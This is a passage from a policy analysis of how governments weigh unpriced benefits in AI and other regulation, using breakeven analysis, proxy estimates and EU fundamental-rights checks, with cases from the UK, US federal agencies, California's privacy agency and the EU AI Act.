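The net present value of binding rules was £7,159 million lower than that of the preferred option, a legal duty on regulators. At a discount rate of 3.5%, £1 a year for ten years is worth £8.32 today if it arrives at the end of each year and £8.61 if it arrives at the start. Dividing each shortfall by these two numbers gives the yearly benefit needed to make up for it:

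| Choice | Shortfall over ten years | Unpriced benefit needed each year | Compared with £127 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on regulators instead of doing nothing | £351 million | £41–42 million | About a third |
| Duty on regulators instead of voluntary principles | £184 million | £21–22 million | About a sixth |
| Binding rules instead of a duty on regulators | £7,159 million | £832–861 million | 6.5 to 6.8 times |

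The required benefit can come from reducing all harms combined, not only discrimination. In the last row, it must be additional to whatever the duty on regulators would have achieved.

Frontier Economics assumed that AI causes 1% of workplace discrimination, at a cost of £1.27 billion. On that basis, a duty on regulators would break even by preventing a little over 3% of AI discrimination, even if it had no other unpriced benefit. Binding rules would have to prevent a further 65 to 68%. That target is demanding, but it depends heavily on the 1% assumption. If AI causes 5% of discrimination, the target falls to 13 or 14%, and any reduction in other harms lowers it further.

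The calculation assumes that the £127 billion is a yearly figure, although the department did not know what period it covered. If £127 million were the benefit over the whole ten years, the preferred option would need 2.8 times that amount to break even, and binding rules would need 56 times. The calculation also treats the department's totals as values at the start of the ten years, assumes the same benefit every year, and does not adjust the 2018 discrimination figure for inflation. It uses the department's estimate of compliance costs, which is probably too high because it seems to count one-off work every year. Each £1 billion off the cost of binding rules would lower the yearly benefit they need by about £120 million.

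Even so, these results make a better argument against binding rules than the department's ranking by net present value, which put doing nothing first whatever anyone believed about harm. Under the breakeven figures, supporters of binding rules would have to show that such rules would prevent over £800 million more harm a year than a duty on regulators would.

### Prison rape and wheelchair access

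In 2012 the US Department of Justice set national standards for preventing rape in prisons, at a cost of $468.5 million a year. It did not estimate how many rapes the standards would prevent, but it did put a value on preventing one. A survey in one region had asked people what they would pay to prevent a rape, which implied about $310,000 per victim. Compensation in the legal system implied about $480,000 for an adult, and the department used $675,000 for a juvenile. The department put the total cost of sexual abuse in custody at almost $52 billion a year. The standards would therefore cover their cost if they reduced the number of victims by 1,671 a year, or less than 1%.

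Sunstein broadly approves of this analysis, but he thinks the department should have explained why it expected to prevent at least 1,671 cases. He also objects to the survey, because it asked about rape in general and questioned the public rather than the people at risk. Asking prisoners what they would pay would not have been much better, since most have little money. He concludes that compensation awards were probably the best measure available.

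Because the standards passed so easily, several commentators urged the department to make them stricter. It refused, partly because states might not fully implement stricter standards. In *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein, law professor Farber (2014) calls the department's grounds dubious. States that ignored part of the standards would lose some of the benefits but also avoid the corresponding costs. Farber argues that breakeven analysis makes such refusals easier because it compares the proposed rule only with no rule, although US agencies are supposed to look for the version with the largest net benefit.

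An agency can correct this by calculating a breakeven point for each step up in strictness. The department's figures imply a cost of about $280,000 for each of the 1,671 victims. At that value, standards that cost another $100 million a year would have needed to prevent about 360 more cases a year to break even. The department could then have asked whether the stricter standards would likely prevent that many.

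The Department of Justice had also used the method in 2010, for a rule on access for disabled people. One part required more space in single-user toilets, so that people could move from a wheelchair to the toilet from the side, often without help. The department could not price the avoided humiliation, so it calculated what each visit would have to be worth in safety, independence and dignity:

| | Door opens outwards | Door opens inwards |
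|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost not covered by monetised benefits | $32.6 million | $19.1 million |
| Yearly visits by people with relevant disabilities | 677 million | 8.7 million |
| Breakeven value per visit | Just under 5 cents | About $2.20 |

Nobody had measured the value of dignity, but 5 cents is so little that the first requirement is easy to accept. The second, at $2.20 a visit, is harder to judge. Sunstein warns that a large cost can look trivial when it is divided into small units. An employee who uses the toilet twice a day for 300 working days makes 600 visits a year, so access would have to be worth $1,320 a year to that person. This may well be a fair price for using a toilet without help, but the annual figure requires more thought.

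The same risk arises with AI rules, because people may encounter an AI system thousands of times a year. A rule that costs £100 million and affects 10 billion chatbot conversations needs a penny of benefit per conversation to break even, though nearly all of those conversations may have been harmless without it. The assessor should therefore divide the cost by the number of harms prevented, not by the number of uses.

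### The Online Safety Act

DSIT, the department that assessed the UK's AI options, also relied on breakeven analysis for the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act requires online platforms and search engines to protect users from illegal content and children from some legal but harmful content. DSIT's *The Online Safety Act* (2024) puts the cost at £2.97 billion over ten years, mostly for moderating content.

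Officials estimated the cost of seven harms: child sexual abuse involving physical contact, modern slavery, hate crime, illegal drug sales, cyberstalking, cyberbullying, and fraud through content that users post. They found that the Act would break even if it reduced these harms by an average of 1.3% a year, worth about £345 million. The threshold was 0.9% with lower cost estimates and 1.7% with higher ones. They calculated that a 3% reduction would bring £2.30 of benefits for every pound spent, and a 5% reduction £3.80.

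DSIT called this approach very conservative because it counted only seven of the harms. It left out, for example, content that promotes suicide or eating disorders, although one of the Act's aims was to protect children from such content. Counting more harms would lower the percentage needed to break even.

But the threshold can also fall for reasons unrelated to how well a law works. For the draft law, the UK government's *The Online Safety Bill* put it at 3.1%, or about £201 million a year. The estimate fell to 2.1% in 2022 and 1.3% in 2024, even though the yearly benefit needed had risen to £345 million. *The Online Safety Act 2023* (2024), the opinion of the UK's review body, the Regulatory Policy Committee, attributes the latest fall to a rise in the estimated ten-year cost of the harms, from £135 billion to £254 billion. The cost rose mainly because cyberstalking appeared to be much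 more common than officials had thought.

When a harm turns out to be more common, a law against it can prevent more of it, so a lower threshold is reasonable. However, the new figures were not evidence that platforms could reduce cyberstalking. On its web page for the assessment, *Potential impact of the Online Safety Bill* (2024), the UK government wrote that the Act must prevent "just 1.3% of online harms". The word "just" suggests that this would be easy, but according to the RPC, DSIT itself acknowledged that there was little evidence on whether the benefits would reach the level needed.

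The RPC also pointed out that most of the harms in the calculation were already crimes, and asked DSIT to explain why existing laws and policing were not enough. An assessor of an AI rule would face the same question about discrimination or fraud, which are illegal with or without AI. Even when the total cost of a crime is enormous, a new duty on companies may prevent only a small part of it.

At the consultation stage, the government considered a narrower version of the law that would have cost society about 20% less. The RPC asked why the broader version's extra benefits should exceed its extra costs. If the 20% difference still held for the final Act, the broader version would need to prevent roughly an extra 0.26% of the harms to justify its extra cost. DSIT's single threshold of 1.3% cannot show whether it would.

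AI could also raise the threshold. The RPC noted that traditional moderation methods, such as keyword filtering, may struggle to keep up with AI-generated content, and that moderation may need more investment. If moderation cost twice the £1.9 billion that DSIT expected, the Act would have to reduce the harms by about 2.1% to break even.

### When the answer rests on intuition

Farber's main objection is that breakeven analysis can make a guess look like a calculation. Agencies use the method when they are too uncertain to estimate a benefit, yet it works best when they can set reliable bounds on it. Farber doubts that they can, because officials who work closely together may come to share a mistaken view, and people tend to play down distant or unfamiliar losses. If officials set the upper bound too low, the agency may dismiss a serious harm.

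Intuition can also change with the wording of the question. In the Legal Planet blog post *Unquantified Benefits*, Farber considers a project that would bring a net gain of $5 million but kill a thousand sea otters. Stopping it is worthwhile if an otter is worth at least $5,000. The same trade-off can be described as 50 cents each for ten million people, and many who hesitate at $5,000 an otter might gladly give 50 cents.

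Comparisons with the value of a statistical life can be unreliable. Sunstein thinks it would be hard to defend valuing a modest improvement in water quality as highly as a human life, unless it affected many lakes or rivers. Farber replies that people might reasonably pay the price of one cigarette, about 25 cents, to keep a gallon of pollution out of a lake. At that price, stopping ten factories that each discharge 12,000 gallons a day would be worth about $11 million a year, more than the $9 million that agencies used for a statistical life at the time.

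The value of a statistical life comes from workers' choices about small risks to themselves, while support for disability access or clean lakes may come from millions of people's sense of fairness or love of nature. Farber likens measuring one against the other to "comparing the weight of an apple with the color of an orange". The value of a statistical life is therefore a doubtful upper limit on what a whole society would pay to stop, for example, secret AI surveillance, even though no single person loses as much from being watched as from dying.

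Rules that address several harms create a further difficulty, because the formula needs a single unit. If a rule prevents N₁ units of one harm and N₂ of another, it breaks even when

v₁N₁ + v₂N₂ = C − B

When a rule reduces two unpriced harms, breakeven analysis gives one equation with two unknowns, so many combinations of values break even. Suppose an AI rule's costs exceed its priced benefits by £10 million, and it would prevent 1,000 unfair rejections and 20,000 cases of manipulation by chatbots. The rule breaks even if preventing a rejection is worth £10,000 and preventing a case of manipulation is worth nothing, if the values are £0 and £500, or at combinations in between, such as £5,000 and £250. An assessor can publish these combinations, but readers still have to decide how the two harms compare. DSIT avoided this problem for the Online Safety Act by first converting all seven harms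 into money, using existing estimates of their cost. Assessors often lack such estimates for harms such as manipulation.

A determined agency can also declare almost any rule worth its cost. If a rule breaks even only when the dignity it protects is worth at least $50 million, the agency can assert that it is, and an agency that opposes the rule can assert that it isn't. The calculation doesn't prevent either, but it makes an implausible assertion easier to spot. An official who claims that a modest reporting duty will prevent two thirds of all AI discrimination is easier to challenge than one who claims only that it will bring "significant" benefits.

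Farber finds no evidence that breakeven analysis leads to better decisions than a careful description in words. Sunstein cites no experiment that compares the two, and no follow-up study of whether rules that passed the test delivered enough benefit to break even. Farber therefore considers several alternatives. One is to survey the public, since an official's intuition about the value of an otter deserves no more weight than a bus driver's. Another is to follow the law's purpose. Congress had called for zero tolerance of prison rape, which Farber takes as a reason to resolve doubts in favour of protection.

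Farber also suggests a formal method for cases where the plausible benefits range from below the breakeven point to above it. The agency takes a weighted average of the benefits in the worst and best cases and compares it with the cost. Suppose a rule costs £50 million and its benefits could be anywhere from £10 million to £200 million. A weight of 70% on the worst case gives an average of £67 million, so the rule passes. A weight of 90% gives £29 million, so it fails. The rule breaks even at a weight of about 79%. The agency still has to choose the weight, but it must state how cautious it is being and cannot ignore the extremes.

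### Publishing a guess and correcting it

Masur and Posner (2016), in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation under Uncertainty*, go further than Sunstein. They call the breakeven calculation "idle", because an agency that adopts a rule must already believe that the benefits are large enough to justify it. They argue that the agency should therefore publish its best estimate of the benefits, even if that is little more than a guess, and state its confidence in that estimate.

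They illustrate this with a new chemical that gives some workers headaches and causes cancer in rats at very high doses. No one has studied its effects on people, and masks for the workers would cost $1 million. An economist might put the benefit of the masks at zero for lack of data. An experienced safety official might instead guess that 100 workers will be exposed, that each has a 1% chance of fatal cancer, and that half will have ten headaches a year worth $20 each. With $6 million for a statistical life, the masks are worth $6,010,000:

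(100 × 1% × $6,000,000) + (50 × 10 × $20) = $6,010,000

Almost all of this comes from the guess of 1%, and the masks would still break even if the true risk were about 0.17%.

Masur and Posner want agencies to plan from the start how they will test such guesses. An agency might review a rule after one or five years, replace guesses with data where it can, and amend or repeal the rule if it no longer passes the cost-benefit test. The White House office that reviews regulations would track whose guesses proved accurate and step in if two agencies gave different values to the same harm.

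Masur and Posner studied 106 major US rules and found that for 77 of them, agencies left out costs or benefits because of missing data or similar uncertainty, by the agencies' own account. Agencies claimed for only nine rules that an effect could not be quantified in principle. Masur and Posner argue that agencies could often have produced at least a partial estimate.

Leaving benefits unpriced can make a rule look hard to justify, as happened with the EPA's rule on mercury from power plants. The EPA priced only one benefit of reducing mercury, the protection of some children's intelligence, at about $5 million a year, and described many others in words. The rule cost $9.6 billion a year. The EPA estimated its total benefits at $37 billion to $90 billion, nearly all from the reduction in fine particles that came with the mercury controls. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against the EPA because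 the agency had not considered costs when it first decided to regulate, but the Court's opinion also emphasized the gap between billions in costs and a few million in benefits.

One objection is that officials will choose whatever guess supports the rule they want. An environmental agency could value a headache at $1,000, and a workplace agency that wanted to please employers could value it at one cent. Masur and Posner accept this danger but reply that officials rely on guesses anyway, and that published guesses are easier to check. They also think valuing a harm at zero is usually a worse guess. For instance, no study can establish how often people will use drones to spy on their neighbours, but the harm is clearly greater than zero.

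This is a strong case for publishing estimates, but the breakeven point is still useful because it shows a reader who distrusts an official's guess how wrong that guess could be before the decision changes. In the chemical example, the masks would still be worthwhile if the risk were almost six times lower than the official believed. If the UK's assessment had included a separate guess for each of its AI options, a reader could have compared each guess with that option's breakeven point.

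Updating also works better for some estimates than for others. If regulators audit hiring software for five years, they can learn how many unfair rejections a testing rule prevents and correct the original estimate, but the audits will not show how much avoiding an unfair rejection is worth to a person.

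## How US agencies and California assessed AI rules

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's, so federal agencies and states have assessed separate rules for particular uses of AI. The federal rules discussed here all date from Joe Biden's presidency, and most have fared badly under Donald Trump. California's privacy agency published a detailed assessment of its rules, then cut the rules back without any change of government.

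### Reports on the most powerful models

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most powerful AI models report to it every quarter. Under the proposal in the Federal Register (2024), a company would have to notify the department of any plans for the next six months to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or to acquire a computing cluster above a certain speed. Officials would then send the company questions about its security, who held the finished model, and the results of safety tests, including whether the model could help terrorists make biological weapons or could copy itself.

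Officials expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, which would together spend 5,000 hours a year on it. They did not convert the hours into money, and they described the benefits only in words. They said the government would learn which models were reliable enough for military equipment and could prepare for hostile uses of AI. The only economic effect they examined at any length was the burden on small businesses, which they judged insignificant because small businesses usually can't afford so much computing power.

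A breakeven calculation would have taken a few lines. At an assumed $100 an hour, 5,000 hours cost $500,000 a year. If a statistical life is worth $14.2 million, the rule would cover that cost by preventing one death every 28 years. The reports would prevent deaths only if officials spotted a danger in them and acted on it, possibly at great cost to the developer. The department called the information "extremely sensitive", and one leak of trade secrets could cost a company far more than the paperwork. But readers could have seen from the calculation that the paperwork was a minor issue compared with leaks and with what the government would do with the reports.

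The department was carrying out an executive order that Biden signed in October 2023. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the department finalized the rule.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department had also proposed that US cloud computing companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could be used for cyberattacks. The main benefit, making it harder for attackers to rent computing power anonymously, would also be difficult to price. This rule was not final either when Trump returned to office. The identity checks were based on a separate order from the end of his first term, so revoking Biden's order weakened the legal basis only for the reports on AI training.

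### Investment apps that steer their users

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, proposed *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), a rule for stockbrokers and investment advisers that use software to predict or guide what investors do. For example, a trading app might detect which notifications make a customer trade more often. The extra trades earn the company money but may lose money for the customer. The rule would have required companies to identify such conflicts of interest and eliminate them or neutralise their effects.

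The SEC said it quantified effects where it could but lacked the information to give even a range for some. For part of the compliance burden, it estimated that a company with complex technology would need 100 hours to evaluate that technology and identify conflicts. One commenter objected that the SEC had not estimated how many pieces of technology a company might have. This is a serious gap, because 100 hours would allow 20 hours for each of five programs but only half an hour for each of 200.

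Another commenter said the SEC had failed to substantiate the benefits. Much of this gap was due to missing data, which the SEC could have tried to collect. Excessive trading costs people money in fees and losses, and a study could compare customers who received the notifications with similar customers who did not, though it would need records that the brokers hold. Even with those records, the SEC would have had no price for the autonomy a customer loses when an app manipulates them into a trade that happens to make money.

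Uyeda (2023), an SEC commissioner, opposed the proposal partly because of how the agency used such documents. He criticised the idea that a vague request for comment, or "a glancing discussion in the economic analysis", gives the public enough notice of what a final rule may contain.

The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, after its leadership had changed. The withdrawal notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), covers a group of proposals issued between March 2022 and November 2023. The SEC wrote that it did not intend to finalize them and would issue a new proposal if it returned to the subject. The notice did not mention the costs or benefits of the predictive data analytics proposal.

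### Model cards for hospital software

Hospitals use software to make predictions, such as which patients are likely to develop a dangerous infection. ONC (2024), the health department's office for health information technology, updated its standards for certified health software in a rule known as HTI-1, which took effect in February 2024. According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), developers that supply predictive tools with certified software must disclose details about the tools, including how they built and tested them, in what the office calls AI "model cards". If a model card shows that a tool was trained only on adults, a hospital can decide not to use it on children.

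The disclosure requirement began to apply at the start of 2025, Healthcare Dive reported. On 22 December 2025, the same office, now called ASTP/ONC, proposed removing it in a package called HTI-5, which would also remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria. The office described the package as a way to reduce the burden on developers (ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025)). According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, officials justified dropping the model cards by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

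The lack of demonstrated utility would be a good reason if hospitals had ignored the cards, but developers had been providing them for less than a year. A card helps patients only if someone at the hospital reads it and avoids a mistake by changing a decision. To detect an effect on patients' health, researchers would need to compare many hospitals, probably over several years. Officials could get an earlier indication by asking hospitals how often a card had changed their choice or use of a tool.

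### California's first estimate

California voters created the California Privacy Protection Agency in 2020 to enforce the state's privacy law. The agency's draft rules would have required many businesses to audit their cybersecurity and assess the privacy risks of how they use personal data. The rules would also have let people opt out of automated systems that make or influence important decisions about them, and see how those systems had used their data.

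California requires an economic assessment for rules with an impact above $50 million. But according to the state's standard form, estimating the dollar value of benefits is "not specifically required by rulemaking law, but encouraged". The agency hired consultants and academics to do the work. Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, estimated a total cost to businesses of $3.5 billion in the first year and an average of $1 billion a year over ten years:

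| Part of the rules | First-year cost | Yearly cost afterwards | Benefit in money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.0 billion | $308–615 million | Less cybercrime (joint estimate with risk assessments) |
| Automated decisions | $835 million | $125–250 million | None |
| Updates to existing privacy rules | $369 million | Not estimated | None |
| Risk assessments | $207 million | $31–62 million | Less cybercrime (joint estimate with audits) |

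The $835 million cost estimate for automated decisions is mostly guesswork. The consultants assumed, from their own understanding of the rules, that compliance would take a software developer 300 hours, which at $91.14 an hour comes to about $27,300 per business. They also did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses under the privacy law used automated systems in ways that the rules covered, so they calculated the cost for 25%, 50% and 100% of them and averaged the results.

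The only benefit with a price was a reduction in cybercrime. The consultants projected the losses that Californians would report to the FBI from seven kinds of crime, such as ransomware and identity theft. They assumed that victims report only 20% of losses and that the rules would prevent 12.6% of them. For 2027, this gives

$2.4 billion ÷ 20% × 12.6% ≈ $1.5 billion

For 2036, the same calculation starts from $105.2 billion of reported losses and gives a benefit of $66.3 billion.

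The 12.6% is a proxy from a worldwide IBM survey of companies. Companies that largely failed to comply with cybersecurity rules had data breaches that cost 12.6% more than average. This doesn't show that noncompliance caused the difference, since a careless company may be bad at both compliance and security. The 20% comes from victims of a single ransomware group, and using it multiplies the benefit by five.

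The growth in crime has an even larger effect. The consultants divided each crime's total growth over several years by the number of years and compounded the result, which overstates fast growth. If losses rise from $1 million to $8 million over seven years, the method gives a rate of 100% a year, but losses growing at that rate would reach $128 million in seven years. The projection implies that these seven crimes would cost Californians over $500 billion in 2036, including unreported losses. That is more than a tenth of the state's current economic output.

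The consultants also used different numbers of businesses to estimate costs and benefits. They averaged their three guesses about how many businesses the rules would cover when estimating the cost of risk assessments, but used only the highest guess, that all 52,326 would have to comply, when estimating the benefit. Counting only the 25,167 businesses that would have to do cybersecurity audits would have roughly halved the benefit in 2027, to $734 million.

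If losses grew by 10% a year from 2027, the consultants' method would give a ten-year benefit of about $24 billion, still well above the cost of roughly $10 billion. If the adjustment for unreported losses were also removed, the benefit would be $4.8 billion, less than the cost. The consultants called their estimate conservative, but they had hardly tested the assumptions that determined whether the benefits exceeded the costs.

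### Privacy and autonomy in words

Behnke and colleagues wrote that "the vast majority" of the expected benefits could not be quantified. They had no data to quantify the benefits of the rules on automated decisions, so they described these benefits over several pages, citing research on each. They expected people to have more control over their data and to understand more decisions about them, and employers to use fewer biased hiring tools. They wrote that less discrimination might also improve people's health.

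The description gives reasonable grounds to think the rules would do some good, but it could not help the agency decide how strict to make them. The consultants also considered a milder package and a stricter one, and wrote that the same unquantified benefits applied to both. They estimated that first-year costs would be 31% lower under the milder package and 83% higher under the stricter one, but did not indicate how much privacy or fairness people would lose or gain.

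The agency could have used breakeven analysis. If yearly costs after the first year are in the middle of the consultants' range, the rules on automated decisions would cost an average of about $250 million a year over ten years. If preventing one unfair decision about a job, loan or home is worth $10,000, the rules would break even by preventing about 25,000 such decisions a year, in a state of 39 million people. Nobody knows whether they would have prevented that many, but the number is specific enough for employers, lenders and civil rights groups to debate. Any value people place on controlling their data would lower it.

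### What California cut

Business groups argued that the assessment was too favorable to the rules. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, published a report by Capitol Matrix Consulting that concluded the agency had drastically underestimated the costs and overestimated the savings. The problems with the crime projection support the claim about savings. CalChamber also argued that the agency was exceeding its legal powers and interfering with work by the legislature and the governor.

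According to Carrier Management (2025), lawmakers and Governor Gavin Newsom joined business groups in warning that the rules would be costly and might stifle innovation. In April 2025 the agency's board told staff to narrow the rules on automated decisions. Newsom wrote that he was pleased. Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) reports that the board's chair, Jennifer Urban, described the resulting draft as "cut to the bone".

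The agency's staff cut their estimate of the first-year cost of the rules on automated decisions by 83%, to $143 million, and expected the rules to no longer apply to 90% of the businesses originally covered. The new figure matches the old cost of about $27,300 per business multiplied by 10% of the original 52,326 businesses. The saving therefore seems to come entirely from covering fewer businesses, not from lower compliance costs for each one.

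The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) explains that the agency narrowed its definition to cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces a human decision, and no longer technology that "substantially facilitates" one. Suppose a recruiter uses software to rank job applicants, reads the top applications and chooses whom to interview. The first draft could have covered the ranking software, but the final rules do not if the recruiter understands the ranking, considers other relevant information and has the authority to depart from the ranking. The rules would still cover the software if the recruiter simply approved its choices.

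The agency also dropped insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services from its list of important decisions. Several benefits that the consultants had described depended on other provisions that it removed:

| Benefit described in 2024 | Provision behind it | Change in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer biased hiring tools | Employers must test a tool for bias before using it without an opt-out | The tool must not unlawfully discriminate, but employers need not have tested it |
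| Fewer personalised prices and less advertising from poor-quality sellers | Right to opt out of profiling for targeted advertising | Removed |
| Systems that identify or profile people by their bodies work properly and without bias | Businesses must evaluate these systems | Removed |
| Better-informed consumers | Notice within 15 days of an unfavourable automated decision | Removed, but businesses must still give notice before using the technology |
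| More accurate data | Risk assessments must cover the quality of the data | Removed |

The agency usually explained that a deletion would "simplify implementation for businesses at this time". It said it might revisit the two main definitions later. Many of the core rights remain. People can still ask how an automated system reached an important decision about them, and they can often opt out, though a business may offer an appeal to a human instead.

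The consultants' milder package would have exempted 20% of businesses from the rules on automated decisions. None of the alternatives they compared came close to the 90% exempted by the final cuts, so their assessment did not compare the rules the board eventually chose with the ones it gave up.

The agency's new totals also made it hard to see any loss. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025) reports that the ten-year cost fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, from August 2025, gives these comparisons:

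| Version | Ten-year benefit | Ten-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted rules | $282 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Milder alternative | $60.1 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Stricter alternative | $186 billion | $19.6 billion |

These figures make little sense together, because the milder alternative costs more than the adopted rules and the stricter one brings smaller benefits than they do. The agency probably revised the figures for its own rules after narrowing them but kept older figures for the alternatives, which makes the adopted rules look better than both. The table also omits what people lost when the agency removed the provisions on advertising and bias testing. Those provisions had no monetised benefit, so removing them reduced the costs and left the total monetised benefits unchanged.

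The estimate of job losses barely changed either. The consultants had predicted 98,000 fewer jobs in the first year, and the agency now predicted 92,000, even though the first-year cost had fallen by 64%. CalChamber called the economic analysis "paper-thin" and complained that even according to this analysis, tens of thousands of Californians would be out of work.

Consumer and worker groups objected that the rules had become too weak. Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* describes a meeting at which industry groups supported the cuts and gig workers spoke against them. TechEquity, a nonprofit that campaigns for economic fairness, said the rules had become "weaker and weaker" and warned that they might not cover software for analysing insurance claims.

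The board adopted the rules in July 2025, and the state's Office of Administrative Law approved them that September (California Privacy Protection Agency, *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*, 2025). The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

### How much the assessments mattered

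| Rule | Main benefit without a price | How officials treated it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce: reports on advanced models | Warning of dangerous capabilities | Description | Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025 |
| SEC: predictive analytics | Investors free from manipulation | No range for some effects | SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025 |
| Health department: model cards | Better choice and use of medical software | Cited a lack of demonstrated utility when proposing removal | In force from 2025, with removal proposed that December |
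| California: automated decisions | Control over data, less discrimination | Long description | Agency narrowed the rules, then adopted them in July 2025 |

California came closest to putting a bound on an unpriced benefit. Its privacy agency wrote on the state's form that the unquantified benefits were "much more significant" than the unquantified costs, but it gave no figure for either and did not explain how it compared them. The agency had already guessed the number of businesses and hours of work for its cost estimate, so it could have guessed a minimum number of unfair decisions prevented.

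The change of president explains what happened to the federal rules better than the cost estimates do. The Commerce Department's reporting rule might have cost only $500,000 a year in staff time, yet it lost its basis on the first day of the new administration, while California adopted rules estimated to cost $4.8 billion over ten years. How far a rule had progressed also mattered. The president could revoke an order with a signature, and the SEC could withdraw an unfinished proposal with a short notice. The health department's rule was already in force, so officials had to propose and justify a new rule to remove the model cards.

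Better estimates of the benefits might have made these reversals harder to defend, especially in court, but would not necessarily have prevented them, as the EPA's reversal on wetlands showed.

The assessment probably had more influence in California, where the same governor remained in office throughout. It gave opponents of the rules an official figure of $3.5 billion, while supporters had no comparable figure for privacy or fairness. But pricing the benefits would not have weakened the legal objection that the agency was exceeding its powers. A priced benefit did not fully protect a provision either. The first-year cost of the rules on automated decisions fell by 83%, while the cost of the rest of the package, including the cybersecurity audits, fell by about 60%. Some of that 60% came from a changed assumption about what businesses already did, not from weaker protection.

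Several of these rules would have produced information, which is especially hard to value in advance because the benefit depends on what officials or the public learn from it and then do. California's agency originally wanted businesses to submit short versions of their risk assessments. Under the final rules, businesses need to report little more than how many assessments they did and what kinds of data and activities these covered, unless officials ask for the full documents. The short versions could have helped a future assessor estimate how often businesses expect their systems to harm people and learn what they do to prevent it.

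## Treating dignity and autonomy as limits rather than benefits

When officials use proxy prices, scores or breakeven points, they treat a right as a benefit to weigh against costs. They can instead treat it as a limit and drop any option that violates it, however much the option would save. Suppose a government could save £300 million a year by having a chatbot frighten eligible people out of applying for disability benefits. An analyst who weighs effects has to decide whether the fear and hardship matter more than the savings, while one who treats dignity as a limit rejects the plan before comparing costs.

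### The EU's rights check, step by step

The EU sets out its limits in the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has the same legal force as the EU treaties. The Court of Justice can strike down an EU law that breaches the Charter. Commission staff therefore check the effects on rights when they write an impact assessment. The European Commission's *Better Regulation Toolbox* (2023) states that a simple cost-benefit analysis is "not sufficient" for this check.

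Staff first list the rights that each option affects. Article 1 of the Charter protects human dignity, Article 7 private life, Article 8 personal data and Article 21 freedom from discrimination. Article 16 protects the freedom to conduct a business, so a ban on an AI product also restricts a right. Autonomy has no article of its own. The European Commission linked autonomy to dignity in its 2021 assessment of the AI Act, and said that dignity requires treating every person with respect and not "as a mere 'object'".

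Staff then ask whether any of these rights is absolute, meaning that no aim can justify restricting it. The Charter doesn't list the absolute rights, so the Commission relies on court rulings to identify them. It names the bans on slavery, child labour, torture, and inhuman or degrading treatment as absolute. A government cannot defend torture, for example, by showing that it improves national security. Staff must discard any option that restricts an absolute right, without further analysis.

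Most rights are qualified, so a government may restrict them if it meets the conditions in Article 52 of the Charter. The table applies these conditions to an imaginary law that lets police scan faces at football stadiums to find fans who are banned from matches.

| Condition | Face scanning at stadiums |
|---|---|
| Clear and predictable rules set out the restriction | The law must state who can be on the watchlist and when police may scan |
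| It serves a public interest or protects other people's rights | Preventing violence would qualify |
| It is necessary | It fails if checking names on tickets would work equally well |
| It is proportionate to the aim | Scanning 50,000 people to find one who once threw a bottle might fail |
| It preserves the essence of the right | A permanent record of where everyone goes might fail |

In 2010 the Court of Justice struck down EU rules that made governments publish the names of individuals who received farm subsidies, because the rules failed the necessity condition. The Court accepted that transparency was a legitimate aim, but found no sign that the EU institutions had considered milder versions of the rules, such as deciding whom to name by how much aid they received. The European Commission's *Operational Guidance on taking account of Fundamental Rights in Commission Impact Assessments*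 (2011) uses the case as a warning to staff.

This condition excludes an intrusive option only if a milder one is equally effective. If ticket checks would keep out 80% of banned fans and face scanning 95%, the condition excludes neither. Officials must then decide whether stopping an additional 15% of banned fans justifies scanning everyone. This is the proportionality condition, and it requires weighing the benefit against the intrusion, though without pricing either.

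The check differs most from cost-benefit analysis when an option fails it. Under the 2011 guidance, if an option violates one right, benefits to another right or to the economy cannot make up for it. The European Commission's *Revised operational guidance on taking account of fundamental rights* (2025) keeps the instruction to discard options that clearly violate rights. It also warns staff against adding up different types of impact, because the total could be misleading.

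The Commission has been inconsistent about whether human dignity is an absolute right. Its 2011 checklist gave dignity as an example, but the 2023 list leaves it out. The question matters for AI because people can describe almost any objectionable system as an affront to dignity. If dignity is absolute, officials must either define it narrowly or ban many systems.

### How the Commission chose which AI practices to ban

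The first draft of the AI Act's impact assessment proposed banning four practices. The European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected that draft. Among other things, it wanted a "firm justification" for choosing those four and asked the Commission to consider alternatives, because policymakers needed to know about such choices before deciding.

In the published assessment, the Commission proposed banning manipulation, social scoring and some uses of facial recognition (discussed below). The ban on manipulation covered AI that influences people through techniques they cannot consciously notice, or that exploits vulnerable groups such as children. The Commission argued that algorithms were getting better at steering important decisions in this way, which interferes with personal autonomy.

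Social scoring meant public authorities rating people's trustworthiness from their behaviour in many areas of life and then treating those with low ratings worse in an unrelated area. For example, a city might refuse someone public housing because they had returned library books late. The Commission argued that this conflicts with democracy, freedom, dignity and equality before the law.

The European Commission supported these choices with recommendations from bodies such as UNICEF and the Council of Europe, and with an open letter from more than 60 campaign groups. It did not estimate how many people the practices harmed. This is a reasonable way to justify a limit, since slavery would be wrong even if it had only one victim. But the Commission's reasoning about exactly which practices to ban was less consistent.

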